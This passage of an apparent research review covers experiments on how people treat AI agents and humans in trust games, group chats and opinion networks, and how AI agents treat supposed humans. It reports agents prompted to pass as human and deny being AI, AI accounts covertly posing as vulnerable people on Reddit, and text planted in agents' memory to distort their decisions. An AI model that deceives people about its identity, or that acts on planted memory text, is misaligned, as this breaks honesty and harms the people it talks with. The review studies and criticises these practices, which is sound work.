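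*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on the two explanations. In its games, ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a participant, who received the money. Two of the games come close to testing one explanation each.

In the coordination game, both players choose one of five names (Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars or Saturn) and earn 5 units each if they match and 2 if they don't. Players want to match whether or not they care about their partner, so only their expectations of what the partner will choose should affect their choice. With a human partner, 69 per cent of players chose the most popular name, compared with 60 per cent with ChatGPT. People were right to expect ChatGPT to choose differently, since it rarely chose the most popular name.

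The recipient in a trust game moves last and has nothing left to predict. Recipients returned 2.55 units out of a possible 6 when a person had decided to trust them, and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. This suggests less concern for the partner, although a person was still going to receive the money. (Recipients may also feel less gratitude when their partner didn't make the decision personally, but the index of reciprocity that Dvorak and colleagues calculated showed no significant drop.)

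In questionnaires, participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and said they cared less about equality when the AI was deciding. Both explanations therefore seem to apply in these games, and probably in the bargaining study too. It is still unknown how much each contributed to the 12-point splits.

### Partners without a label

Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding gave two answers for every game, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 per cent cooperated with a human and 49 per cent with ChatGPT. Asking for both answers together may have encouraged people to make them differ. Participants in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues saw only one label each, so they did not answer for both kinds of partner.

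Other participants gave only one answer, knowing that their partner might have secretly delegated the decision. Dvorak and colleagues combined all decisions into an index of how much the decisions favoured the players' payoffs. Where partners could delegate openly, the index was 0.71 for decisions towards a human and 0.63 for decisions towards ChatGPT. It was 0.71 when participants did not know which of the two they faced.

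Partners in the secret condition delegated 41 per cent of their decisions. If people had weighted their behaviour accordingly, the index would have been

0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68

Participants also said afterwards that they expected many partners to delegate to ChatGPT, but they behaved as if each partner were human. A missing label therefore had the same effect as a human label, at least in single games without feedback. If people in a group with hidden identities do the same, they will treat everyone alike, even if they would treat a known AI worse.

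This default may not last. The experiment used an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, and only about half of the participants had tried ChatGPT before. People who now meet AI agents every day may be quicker to suspect that an unlabelled partner is an AI, and over repeated rounds they can also look for signs of this in how it plays.

### A group in which the label hardly mattered

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, two of whom also worked on the bargaining study, found that labelling a partner as human or AI made almost no difference. Groups of three people and one program played ten rounds of a public-goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and contributions to the shared pot were multiplied by 1.5. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

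People gave 0.4 tokens less when the program had an AI label, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The researchers treated differences below 5 tokens as unimportant, and this time the equivalence test succeeded. They had not preregistered the test, but the interval is narrow enough to be informative for readers who prefer a different threshold.

Five tokens are about 0.24 standard deviations of the participants' average contributions. The public-goods result therefore rules out a label effect as large as the bargaining study's gap of 0.44 standard deviations. It doesn't rule out one as small as the 7-point difference in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, which is about 0.14 standard deviations and would correspond to roughly 3 tokens. The comparison is rough because the standard deviations measure different things, but some of the apparent conflict between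 the studies may only reflect imprecise estimates.

The rest probably comes from the design. After each round, participants saw the group's total contribution but not who had given what, so they couldn't tell whether the supposed AI was generous or selfish. There was no detectable difference in what people contributed between groups where the program gave 100 tokens every round and groups where it gave none. Since they hardly reacted to the program's behaviour, their weak reaction to its label is not surprising. Mutzner and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the total hides individual behaviour and dilutes the program's influence.

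Participants also could not treat the AI worse than the other members. Every token a player withholds reduces each of the other three members' payoffs by 0.375 tokens, so anyone who contributes less out of dislike for the AI also hurts two people. Even strong prejudice against the AI might therefore have no visible effect on contributions. By contrast, a bargainer can take a point from the supposed AI and give it to the supposed human, and a player in a two-person prisoner's dilemma affects only their partner.

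Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority protected the AI from worse treatment. The bargaining study casts doubt on this as a general rule, because the gap there was larger when two of the three players appeared human (£0.223) than when two appeared to be AI (£0.117). In that study, two players shown as human could make a deal without the third, but no pair could do this in the public-goods game.

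Disbelief may also have weakened the label's effect. In the public-goods study, 18.6 per cent of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, while 9.2 per cent in the bargaining study said they had doubted whether the supposed AI players were AI. The questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Removing the doubters from the public-goods data still left no significant label effect, although the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

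Researchers could show each member's contribution while keeping the common pot, to test whether the label made no difference because contributions were hidden. If the label still made no difference, they could let players send tokens to individual members. This would show whether people had treated the AI equally by choice or because the game gave them no alternative.

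## Choosing partners among people and undisclosed bots

Players who choose their own partners can favour humans or AI agents, which they can't do when everyone contributes to a common pot. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave people this choice in three experiments with 975 participants in the UK and the US. The bots all ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024.

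Each round is a trust game in which two candidates compete for one investment. A selector starts with 10 points and sends both candidates a question, such as how many points they will return. After both reply, the selector either keeps the 10 points or gives them all to one candidate, in which case they triple to 30. Meanwhile, each candidate commits to returning some number from 0 to 30 if chosen, without knowing the selector's decision. A candidate who isn't chosen gets nothing. The selector states how many points they expect each candidate to return, and then the screen shows everyone's decisions. The selector gains by investing if the chosen candidate returns more than 10 points.

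Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bot candidates. Players kept their roles, but the computer drew new trios at random every round and never repeated one. Selectors saw the candidates only as A and B, so no candidate could build a personal reputation. Selectors could still learn which kinds of reply or candidate tended to pay well. Each condition had 15 groups.

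When five humans and five bots pair up at random, five ninths of the pairs contain one of each, two ninths contain two humans, and two ninths contain two bots. A selector who always invested, and always chose the bot from a mixed pair, would therefore choose bots in 78 per cent of rounds and humans in 22 per cent.

### Equal choice with hidden identities

In the first experiment, participants did not know whether their group contained bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4, so selectors had good reason to look for bots. But they chose each bot in 41 per cent of rounds and each human in 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

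Someone who knew what to look for could easily have spotted the bots by the length of their replies. These averaged 120 characters, two and a half times the human average of 48, even though the bots' instructions limited them to one sentence. In rounds with one human and one bot, always picking the longer reply would have found the bot 95 per cent of the time. But selectors showed no preference for longer replies. Their choices were suboptimal in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent in all-human groups, though they still earned more than selectors in those groups because the bots they happened to choose paid well.

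The 95 per cent figure measures how well a simple rule separates the two kinds of candidate. It is not the selectors' recognition rate, because they weren't using the rule. When asked at the end, 83 per cent of participants in mixed groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55 per cent of participants in all-human groups.

Selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, so they underestimated bots by 5.4 points and overestimated humans by 1.4. To explain these errors, Jiang and colleagues used a standard learning model in which a surprising result moves a belief part of the way towards what happened. They let a surprise from one kind of candidate also change the belief about the other kind. After a selector chooses a bot,

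surprise = points returned − points expected from bots

new belief about bots = old belief + α × surprise

new belief about humans = old belief + β × surprise

A selector who updates beliefs about humans and bots separately has β = 0. Suppose instead that α and β are both 0.2 and that the selector expects 12 points from everyone. A bot returns 19, which is 7 more than expected, and both beliefs rise to 13.4. In the next round the selector chooses a human, who returns 9, and both beliefs fall to about 12.5. The bot's high return has raised what the selector expects from humans, and the human's low return has lowered what the selector expects from bots. Estimates from the hidden-identity groups showed this spillover in both directions.

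Jiang and colleagues call this misattribution, which might suggest that selectors sorted the candidates into two kinds and then confused them. More likely they never sorted them at all. A simpler model, with one belief covering every candidate, did about as well at predicting what selectors in the hidden groups expected. The version with separate beliefs did better only when selectors could see who was a bot. (Both models assume that selectors learned only from the candidate they chose, although the screen also showed what the other would have returned.)

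Because selectors pooled their experience in this way, they missed that human candidates were returning less. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' account of the first two experiments, reports that human candidates' returns fell from 12.9 points in the first round to 9.7 in the last, which is less than a selector needs to break even. Over the same period, selectors' expectations of them rose from 11.8 to 13.7. Returns also fell in the all-human groups, but selectors' expectations there stayed close to the average return. In the mixed groups, the bots' payments probably hid the decline.

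### A missing bias that the design could not detect

In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues examined whether selectors were biased against bots. In a regression, the return a selector expected strongly predicted whom they chose, but the candidate's true identity did not (coefficient −0.06, standard error 0.21). The researchers took this as evidence against such a bias.

That conclusion is too strong, because the recognition formula from the first section predicts a gap near zero whenever selectors can't tell which candidate is the bot. The regression does show that selectors chose the candidates they expected to pay more, but they stated their expectations after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices. Testing whether selectors would avoid a known bot requires telling them which candidate is the bot.

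### What selectors did when they could see the bots

The second experiment included that condition. All participants learned beforehand that some candidates could be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. Participants in the other groups had to guess, and they divided their investments evenly between humans and bots, so knowing that bots might be present did not help them identify the bots.

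The third experiment kept this design but extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. The table shows how often selectors chose each candidate of a given kind. The last column is the remainder, since there were equal numbers of bot and human candidates.

| Experiment and identities | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, hidden | 1–9 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
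| Second, shown | 1–2 | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second, shown | 6–10 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third, hidden | 10–18 | 50% | 41% | 9% |

In the first two rounds with icons, selectors avoided bots even though they did not expect less from them. They expected 13.7 points from a bot and 12.1 from a human, but the difference was not significant. Perhaps selectors preferred to let a person keep the remaining points, which were worth real money to human candidates. They may also have been less sure what a bot would do. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

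By the last round, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, and they were choosing bots more often. If they invested equally readily whichever kinds of candidate they met, the figures imply that they chose the bot in about a third of mixed pairs at the start and just under two thirds in the second half. Even then, they passed over the bot in at least a third of mixed pairs, although they could expect several more points from it. Some of their initial reluctance may have remained, with the money outweighing it more often. The result shows that selectors learned who paid better, but not whether their feelings about bots changed.

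Bots consistently returned what they had promised, while human candidates tended to return less, particularly in later rounds. Selectors in both conditions learned to discount human promises, but only those who could see from the icons who was a bot learned to trust bots' promises. On average, selectors in the hidden groups earned 3.9 points a round less than they could have, and those who saw the icons earned 2.7 points less.

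When the human candidates lost business in the second experiment, they returned less, which protected their earnings for a while. Jiang and colleagues point out that a candidate who returned more would bear the whole cost, while all the human candidates would benefit from any improvement in humans' reputation. Over 18 rounds, returning less stopped protecting their earnings, and the human candidates earned less in the second half of the game than in the first.

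In the longer game, selectors with icons again avoided bots at first and favoured them later. Bots also overtook humans in the hidden groups, 50 per cent to 41. Between the first and second halves of the game, selectors in these groups shifted away from humans, mainly towards keeping their points. Those whose expectations were least accurate kept them most often. The bots' lead in the hidden groups is therefore best read as a behaviour effect, in which selectors gave up on investments that looked poor and more of those happened to involve humans. The final percentages alone could be mistaken for evidence that selectors had learned to recognise bots or had grown fonder of AI.

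### How GPT-4o came to be generous

The bots returned 19 of the 30 points, or almost two thirds. That would look like kindness, or at least a strong sense of fairness, in a participant whose bonus depended on the points, but GPT-4o had much less at stake because it could not spend what it kept. Its prompt contained the rules, a required answer format and a persona with a name, character and writing style, but no advice on strategy. The model wrote its reply to the selector in one query and chose a number from 0 to 30 in a second query.

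The two-query arrangement may also explain why the bots kept their promises. The second query included the reply that the model had just written, so a model that had promised 20 points would give 20 if it merely tended to stay consistent with the preceding text. Human candidates could remember their promises too, but they had a financial reason to break them.

Even if the generosity reflected concern for someone, the experiments couldn't show that it was concern for people in particular, because every selector was human and there were no AI selectors for comparison. Kumar and colleagues included a random device among the partners in their trust game. A similar control here would show whether GPT-4o also returns 19 points when no person benefits.

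Jiang and colleagues checked whether the behaviour was peculiar to GPT-4o by giving five other models the same instructions and the selectors' questions from the experiments. All five wrote longer replies than people did, and all except mistral-8b-instruct returned more points. The researchers attribute this pattern to the way developers train models to satisfy human preferences. That is plausible, and the exception shows that being a language model isn't enough to make an agent generous. No human selectors chose among these other models, so the check covers only the bots' side of the experiment.

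Other research also finds that models are generous by default. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes simulations in which models are more cooperative and altruistic than people, although the results depend on the prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open-source models with people in repeated games with either fixed or changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who could reward them later. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both settings or cooperated more when their partners changed. If a model cooperates whether or not it will meet the same partner again, its cooperation is weak evidence of its goals with that partner.

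### How far the findings extend

The bots could not learn from earlier rounds, because each query gave GPT-4o only the current question and, when it chose a return, its own reply. It had no information about the competing candidate either. Jiang and colleagues designed it this way to keep the bots' behaviour stable, which also made the selectors' task easier. An agent with a memory and an instruction to earn points might return 19 until selectors trusted bots and then start keeping more. It might also shorten its replies to pass as human.

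Selectors may have overcome their reluctance because the bots' behavior was stable. A selector's suspicion could not make GPT-4o less generous, whereas a suspicious player who defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran could make the bot less cooperative. Each time a selector chose a bot, it was likely to return about 19 points, and selectors also saw what an unchosen bot would have returned.

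The one-off partnerships matter too, because a selector who had a good experience could not go back to the same candidate. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, participants kept the same two partners, so they could reward one they liked without working out what it was. Some briefly doubted that the LLM partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. A selector choosing between two strangers has to rely on what they know about humans and bots in general, so a label showing which is which could help them much more.

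No direct replication of the three experiments appears to have been published. The closest later evidence comes from a repeated trust game and supports only part of the pattern. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that participants had no initial bias for or against AI partners but gradually came to trust them more than human ones. Participants were also more tolerant when an AI partner failed to cooperate, which suggests that their trust didn't depend only on the returns they received.

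In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could chat before every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with another person. They tended to match a human partner's behaviour but to cooperate with the AI unconditionally. So the early avoidance that Jiang and colleagues found is not a general rule. It may depend on whether people can talk to the AI or how familiar they are with AI systems.

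Experience with one kind of partner can also change people's later choices even when no money is involved. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose whether to share their feelings with a human or an AI, and researchers then assigned them to one or the other. Both those who had wanted a human and those who had wanted an AI were more likely to choose the other kind in future after talking to it. A single choice made before people have tried both is therefore a poor measure of a settled preference.

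## Groups with undisclosed AI members

The selectors in the trust games overlooked the length of candidates' replies, an obvious clue to which ones were bots. But they saw only one short message from each candidate. People who talk or work with someone for several minutes get much more evidence, so hiding an AI member from them should be harder.

### Ten minutes of chat

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which 905 people joined three-member text chats that included up to two undisclosed AIs. Each group had ten minutes to rank items salvaged from a plane crash, decide whom a self-driving car should save, or plot a film. Every member appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

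Each agent played either a supportive character, who praised ideas and invited others to speak, or a contrarian one, who questioned and dismissed suggestions. An agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and wrote something half the time, which comes to about 12 messages in ten minutes.

Afterwards, participants recognised 30.8 per cent of their AI teammates as AI and 55.8 per cent of their human teammates as human. They also marked 27.6 per cent of their human teammates as AI, so they were only slightly more likely to suspect an AI teammate than a human one.

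*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* analyses these judgements in more detail. It appears to draw on the same experiment, since both papers report 905 participants, the same tasks and identical results from a pilot with 15 people. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence. The second one kept 786 of the participants, who gave these answers:

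| True identity | Marked AI | Marked human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685 AI teammates | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| 887 human teammates | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The correction for imperfect recognition, which divides the observed gap by q_A + q_H − 1, breaks down here:

0.317 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.125

Dividing by a negative number would turn a dislike of AI into a preference for it. The formula assumes that everyone settles on "human" or "AI", but these participants could also answer "not sure", which lowers both recognition rates. Suppose instead that a player sends a points to teammates they take for AI, h to those they take for human, and u when they can't decide. The difference between what true AI players and true humans receive is then

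(0.317 − 0.276)a + (0.523 − 0.558)h + (0.161 − 0.166)u = 0.041a − 0.035h − 0.005u

A player who sends 10 points to players they think are AIs, 5 when unsure and none to players they think are human would send actual AIs only about 0.4 points more than actual humans, on average. Players were so poor at telling AIs from humans in these chats that even a strong bias for or against AIs would have been very hard to detect.

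The agents still affected their groups. One contrarian agent lowered psychological safety, which is how safe members feel about speaking up or making mistakes, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human teams, and two lowered it by 0.88. In teams with two humans, a supportive agent raised the quality of discussion by 0.59 standard deviations and a contrarian one lowered it by 0.86, as scored by raters who did not know which groups contained AI. But in the survival task, people who worked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings more than people in all-human teams did. A teammate who judged the contrarian agent by its manner would probably call it hostile, although it was following a prompt and apparently helped people think.

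Participants also trusted AI teammates slightly less than human ones, rating them 5.22 and 5.47 respectively on a seven-point scale. The gap is mostly due to how the agents behaved, because the researchers had told half of them to be contrarian. Participants rated those agents 4.87 and the supportive ones 5.57. If the AI teammates had been labelled, the gap might have suggested prejudice against machines, but participants could hardly tell which teammates were machines.

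*Social Blindspot* concludes that AI can shape how a group works without its members noticing. The results support this, but the experiment had no human actors playing the same two characters, so it can't rule out that a rude person would have done as much damage as the rude AI.

### Hiding identity from both sides

In those chats, the agents were prompted to pass as human, so only the people were unaware of the AIs. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues came closer to hiding identity from both the people and the AI in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026). They told people only that they had a "partner", and gave GPT-5 the same instructions plus notes on formatting its answers.

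The partners looked at grids of tangrams, which are figures made from simple geometric shapes. In each round, one partner described a marked figure and the other tried to pick it out. Both then saw whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles for the next round. A game had 50 rounds in five blocks, and each of ten figures came up once per block, so partners could gradually agree on short names for them, which psychologists call conventions. For example, partners might describe a figure at length at first and later call it "the ice skater".

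| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct late in the game | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| Human and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both learned to understand each other, but they described the figures very differently. People mostly compared them to familiar things. The GPT-5 copies almost never relied on comparisons alone. They listed shapes and positions, and their descriptions stayed long.

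Mixed pairs also built less on descriptions that had worked. Jones and colleagues measured the overlap between two descriptions of the same figure by dividing the number of words they shared by the total number of distinct words across both. "Ice skater" and "leaning ice skater", for example, share two words out of three, which gives 0.67. The overlap from one block to the next rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, but reached only 0.30 in mixed pairs. Describers generally stayed closer to their previous description if it had worked. But when GPT-5 described figures to a human, its next description was no closer to the last one after a success than after a failure. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which may have kept mixed pairs from developing short names.

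In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages with human partners became about as short as those in human pairs, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate and repeated fewer of each other's words, so differences in style can't account for the whole problem. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well together, though Jones and colleagues had used games between copies to refine the prompt. They favour the explanation that people and the model interpret the figures differently, whereas two copies interpret them the same way.

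This matters for any experiment in which players choose their partners. If the seven players from the opening example could choose partners for the tangram game, an agent that only wanted points would learn to pick another copy of itself, and a person who only wanted points would learn to pick a person. The group would divide into humans and AIs, although no one in it favoured their own kind. (The AI pairs were also copies of one model, so their success says little about how GPT-5 would get on with a different company's model.)

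The attempt to hide the AI's identity from people failed, at least with the ordinary prompt. In the first experiment, 83 per cent of GPT-5's partners thought it was an AI, while 12 per cent of people with human partners thought their partner was one. Jones and colleagues report no judgements by GPT-5 about its partners. Giving both sides the same instructions avoids telling the model who its partner is, but the model may still work it out or assume that anyone it talks to is a user.

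### When the whole group is the treatment

Replacing a person with an AI agent also affects the rest of the group. The others respond to the agent and then to each other's responses, and they have one fewer person to talk to. A group's composition is therefore a treatment applied to the whole group, so researchers have to compare many groups to measure its effect, even if each group is large.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, compared networks of people, networks of AI agents, and networks with equal numbers of both. Each network was a five-by-five grid. Every position began with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant took over each position and read the latest statements from that position and its neighbours.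 The participant picked the statement the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. People did not know whether a human or an AI had written what they read. All the AI participants ran on xAI's Grok-4-Fast.

Gaubert and colleagues measured polarisation as the variance of the 25 statements' scores, with each statement scored +1 if it supported the claim, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. At the start, 14 statements supported the claim and 11 opposed it, giving a variance of 0.99. By the end, polarisation had fallen to 0.45 in the human network, an average of 0.36 in the AI networks and 0.20 in the mixed network. Neighbours also agreed most in the mixed network. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that AI agents may bridge opposing views, or that mixing two kinds of participant may itself help a network converge.

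However, they ran the human network and the mixed network only once each. The 200 people in the human network sound like a large sample, but between them they produced one final result. The AI networks, which ran 21 times under these instructions, show how much results can vary by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval around their average runs from 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. The difference between the human and mixed networks is only 0.25. If those networks vary as much as the AI ones do, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 would require about

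2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 / 0.25)² ≈ 23

networks of each kind. That means 4,600 people for the human networks and another 2,300 for the mixed ones. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan more runs.

Polarisation in the AI networks also depended strongly on the prompt. When Grok was asked for its own opinion rather than the group's likely consensus, average polarisation ended at 0.57 instead of 0.36. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the human and mixed networks.

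A group's mix of humans and AIs can change how people treat one another as well as how they treat the AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students discussed Thanksgiving in nine online threads over four days. Three threads had only people, three included ordinary AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on real Reddit users. In the AI threads, one agent had a chance to reply after every two human comments. Of the students who posted in human-only threads, 63 per cent received no reply, compared with 27 per cent and 21 per cent in the two kinds of AI thread.

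Students in threads with ordinary agents also replied to each other less, averaging 0.35 replies each, compared with 0.48 in threads without AI and 0.50 in threads with persona agents. The ordinary agents may have answered first, leaving students less reason to reply, so the lower average doesn't establish that these students preferred talking to AI. With three threads in each condition, the differences may also reflect which students happened to be grouped together.

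### What gives an AI member away

People in the three-person chats looked for the wrong signs, suspecting teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted. A statistical model that used features of the same chats was far better at identifying the AI. In groups with two people and one AI, it picked out the AI 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by guessing. It did just as well without timing information. The AI agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") than people did, had a more varied vocabulary and sounded more positive.

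The model learned from chats in which the researchers had labeled each participant as human or AI, but players in a mixed society get no such labels. AI agents may still be better than people at noticing patterns like these. If so, agents could treat other AIs differently from humans even when the people in the group could not tell who was an AI, and a recognition rate measured only among people would not help interpret the agents' choices.

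Researchers can try to mask each cue, but doing so usually changes how the agent behaves. Reply speed is the easiest cue to disguise, by adding a random delay. In the Thanksgiving threads, though, students who received a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who waited longer had typically left. An agent that delays its replies to seem human may therefore have fewer conversations. Gaubert and colleagues did not need delays because their participants saw only finished statements from the previous round, which hid reply speed but also made conversation impossible.

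Message length is harder to hide. The prompts for the three-person chats limited agents to 20 words per message, but agents still wrote longer messages than people did. A strict limit also stops agents from explaining offers or making detailed promises, which the researcher might want to observe.

The agents in those chats had to disguise their style by writing casually, making spelling mistakes and referring to everyday human experiences. If someone asked whether they were an AI, they had to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". An agent with these instructions can't be used to study honesty, because the researcher has already told it to lie.

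Removing consistency as a cue may harm an experiment more than removing any other. To make the GPT-4o bots in the trust game harder to spot, a researcher would have to make them break promises as people did, and then the experiment would no longer measure how trustworthy GPT-4o is.

The tangram game shows the cost of masking several cues at once. In the second experiment, 12 per cent of people thought GPT-5 was human when it used the ordinary prompt, and 59 per cent when it used the humanlike one. People with human partners thought so 84 per cent of the time. Everyone had to choose between human and AI, so the recognition formula works here, and the divisor falls from

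0.88 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.72

to

0.41 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.25

Jones and colleagues describe 59 per cent as no different from random guessing, but the divisor shows that people were still much more likely to judge a real human to be human. The new prompt also made the model more accurate with its human partners, who rated it as more helpful and more adaptable. Those ratings can't show whether people are kinder to a partner they think is human, because the model had also become better at the game.

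### Consent and debriefing

For four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their past posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and after the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the team decided not to publish its results.

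The people in the three-person chats were also deceived, including by agents that falsely claimed to be human. But they had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the conversation had no purpose outside it. The researchers later explained the deception and the reasons for it, and received no complaints. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in a study, and some had come to discuss painful or personal subjects. Telling them later could not restore their choice about whether to take part.

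Debriefing also makes later research harder. Someone who learns that "Kevin" was a program will probably be more suspicious in the next experiment, and online panels use the same people repeatedly. Researchers who don't tell participants about the AI beforehand may therefore find it harder to hide each time.

Chakraborty and colleagues used a different approach. During consent, they told all participants that AI agents might take part, including those who would join human-only threads, and they did not label individual members. Afterwards, 61 per cent of students in the human-only threads thought someone had been an AI, compared with 66 and 64 per cent in the threads that did contain AI. The warning seems to have cost little in secrecy, since suspicion barely depended on whether AI was present. (The question was about the discussion as a whole, so it doesn't give a recognition rate for individual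 members.)

Every thread carried the warning, so the study can't show how much of this suspicion the warning caused. Some of it would probably have arisen anyway, since over half of the participants in Jiang and colleagues' all-human groups suspected a bot even though they hadn't been warned about one.

A warning may even improve a test of attitudes to AI. People who hear nothing about AI have little reason to wonder whether a partner is one, so researchers can learn little from their choices about how they would treat an AI. People who know that some members may be AI have a reason to guess which ones are, although the players in Dvorak and colleagues' games knew this and still treated unlabelled partners as human. But the warning may also make people trust everyone a little less. If every group receives the same warning, researchers can still compare groups with and without AI members,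 but they cannot assume that people would behave the same way in a setting where they never thought about AI.

Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* reports that the researchers who ran the experiment with false bot labels thought the public should be asked to consent in advance to occasional deception about whether they are dealing with a bot, since asking before each conversation would give the answer away. Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher at Umeå University, said people should be able to find out afterwards. An experiment can do both by giving participants a general warning at the start and telling them in a debriefing which members were AI. Blanket permission is harder to defend on a public forum, where people may agree to it without reading it and can't foresee what a hidden agent will say to them.

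## How AI agents treat partners they believe to be human

People made most of the choices in the experiments so far, but researchers have also studied how AI agents treat partners they believe to be human. In the three main studies, they wrote "human" or a description of a person into a prompt. The partners weren't real people, so the studies measure how agents respond to the idea of a human partner, and no actual person gained or lost anything from the agents' choices.

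### Groups that mean nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel used the minimal-group task to study how little it takes to make people favour their own group. Researchers sort participants into two groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they prefer. Each participant then divides points between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to, and keeps none for themselves. People tend to favour their own group even though, as *Truth or Tribe* (2026) notes, membership has no material consequences.

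Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave this task to 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. An agent divided the points by picking one of 13 columns. In this example, a point gained by one recipient costs the other a point:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
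| Recipient 1 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Recipient 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

(The last 7 is probably a misprint for 6.) Column 7 is the even split. When the recipients came from different groups, the one from the agent's own group was always in the top row, so a lower column number means more favouritism.

When both recipients came from the same group, the agents' average choice was just under column 7. When they came from different groups, it fell to 4.17, or roughly 15 points for the agent's own group and 9 for the other. Two other matrices varied how much the other recipient lost when the agent favoured its own side. The average was 4.67 where the other recipient lost about twice as much as the agent's side gained, and 2.84 where it lost about half as much. In the latter matrix, the even split leaves both recipients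 with −2 points, while column 1 gives them 19 and −14, a higher total. Some of the apparent loyalty there may therefore be a preference for more points overall, with group membership determining only which recipient gets more.

Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The bias disappeared in all three matrices, and in the example above the average choice was 6.72.

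The uneven splits came back when the researchers planted text in the agents' instructions or memories that denied or doubted that the partners were real people. Text in the instructions had a small effect (6.38 in the example matrix), and text in memory had a large one (3.05). Someone who can write to an agent's instructions or memory can therefore manipulate its beliefs about who its partners are, although filtering unverified identity claims out of both restored the even splits.

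Wang and colleagues describe this as a bias that persists when agents are uncertain whether a partner is human. However, none of their conditions simply left the question open. Seyedin and colleagues did this by telling agents that some players were human without saying which. One version of Wang and colleagues' planted text instructed agents to treat every partner as system-generated, which was accurate because the experiment contained no humans. An agent that favoured its own group after reading that text was not discriminating against anyone it believed to be human.

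It is also unclear whom the agents considered their own kind. Their profiles describe them as pupils at a boarding school, and nothing in the prompts printed in the paper identifies them as AIs. One agent said it chose column 1 because this rewarded "my classmate in Group A", which shows favouritism towards a group but is little evidence of favouritism towards AIs.

### Agreeing with a wrong majority

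Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they were AIs and tested their conformity, which here means giving up a correct answer to agree with a wrong majority. They tested 12 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of comparing line lengths.

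Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers scripted these answers and changed only the participants' labels. For comparison, they also told each model that it belonged to Group Blue and labelled the others Blue or Green.

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the models agreed |
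|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
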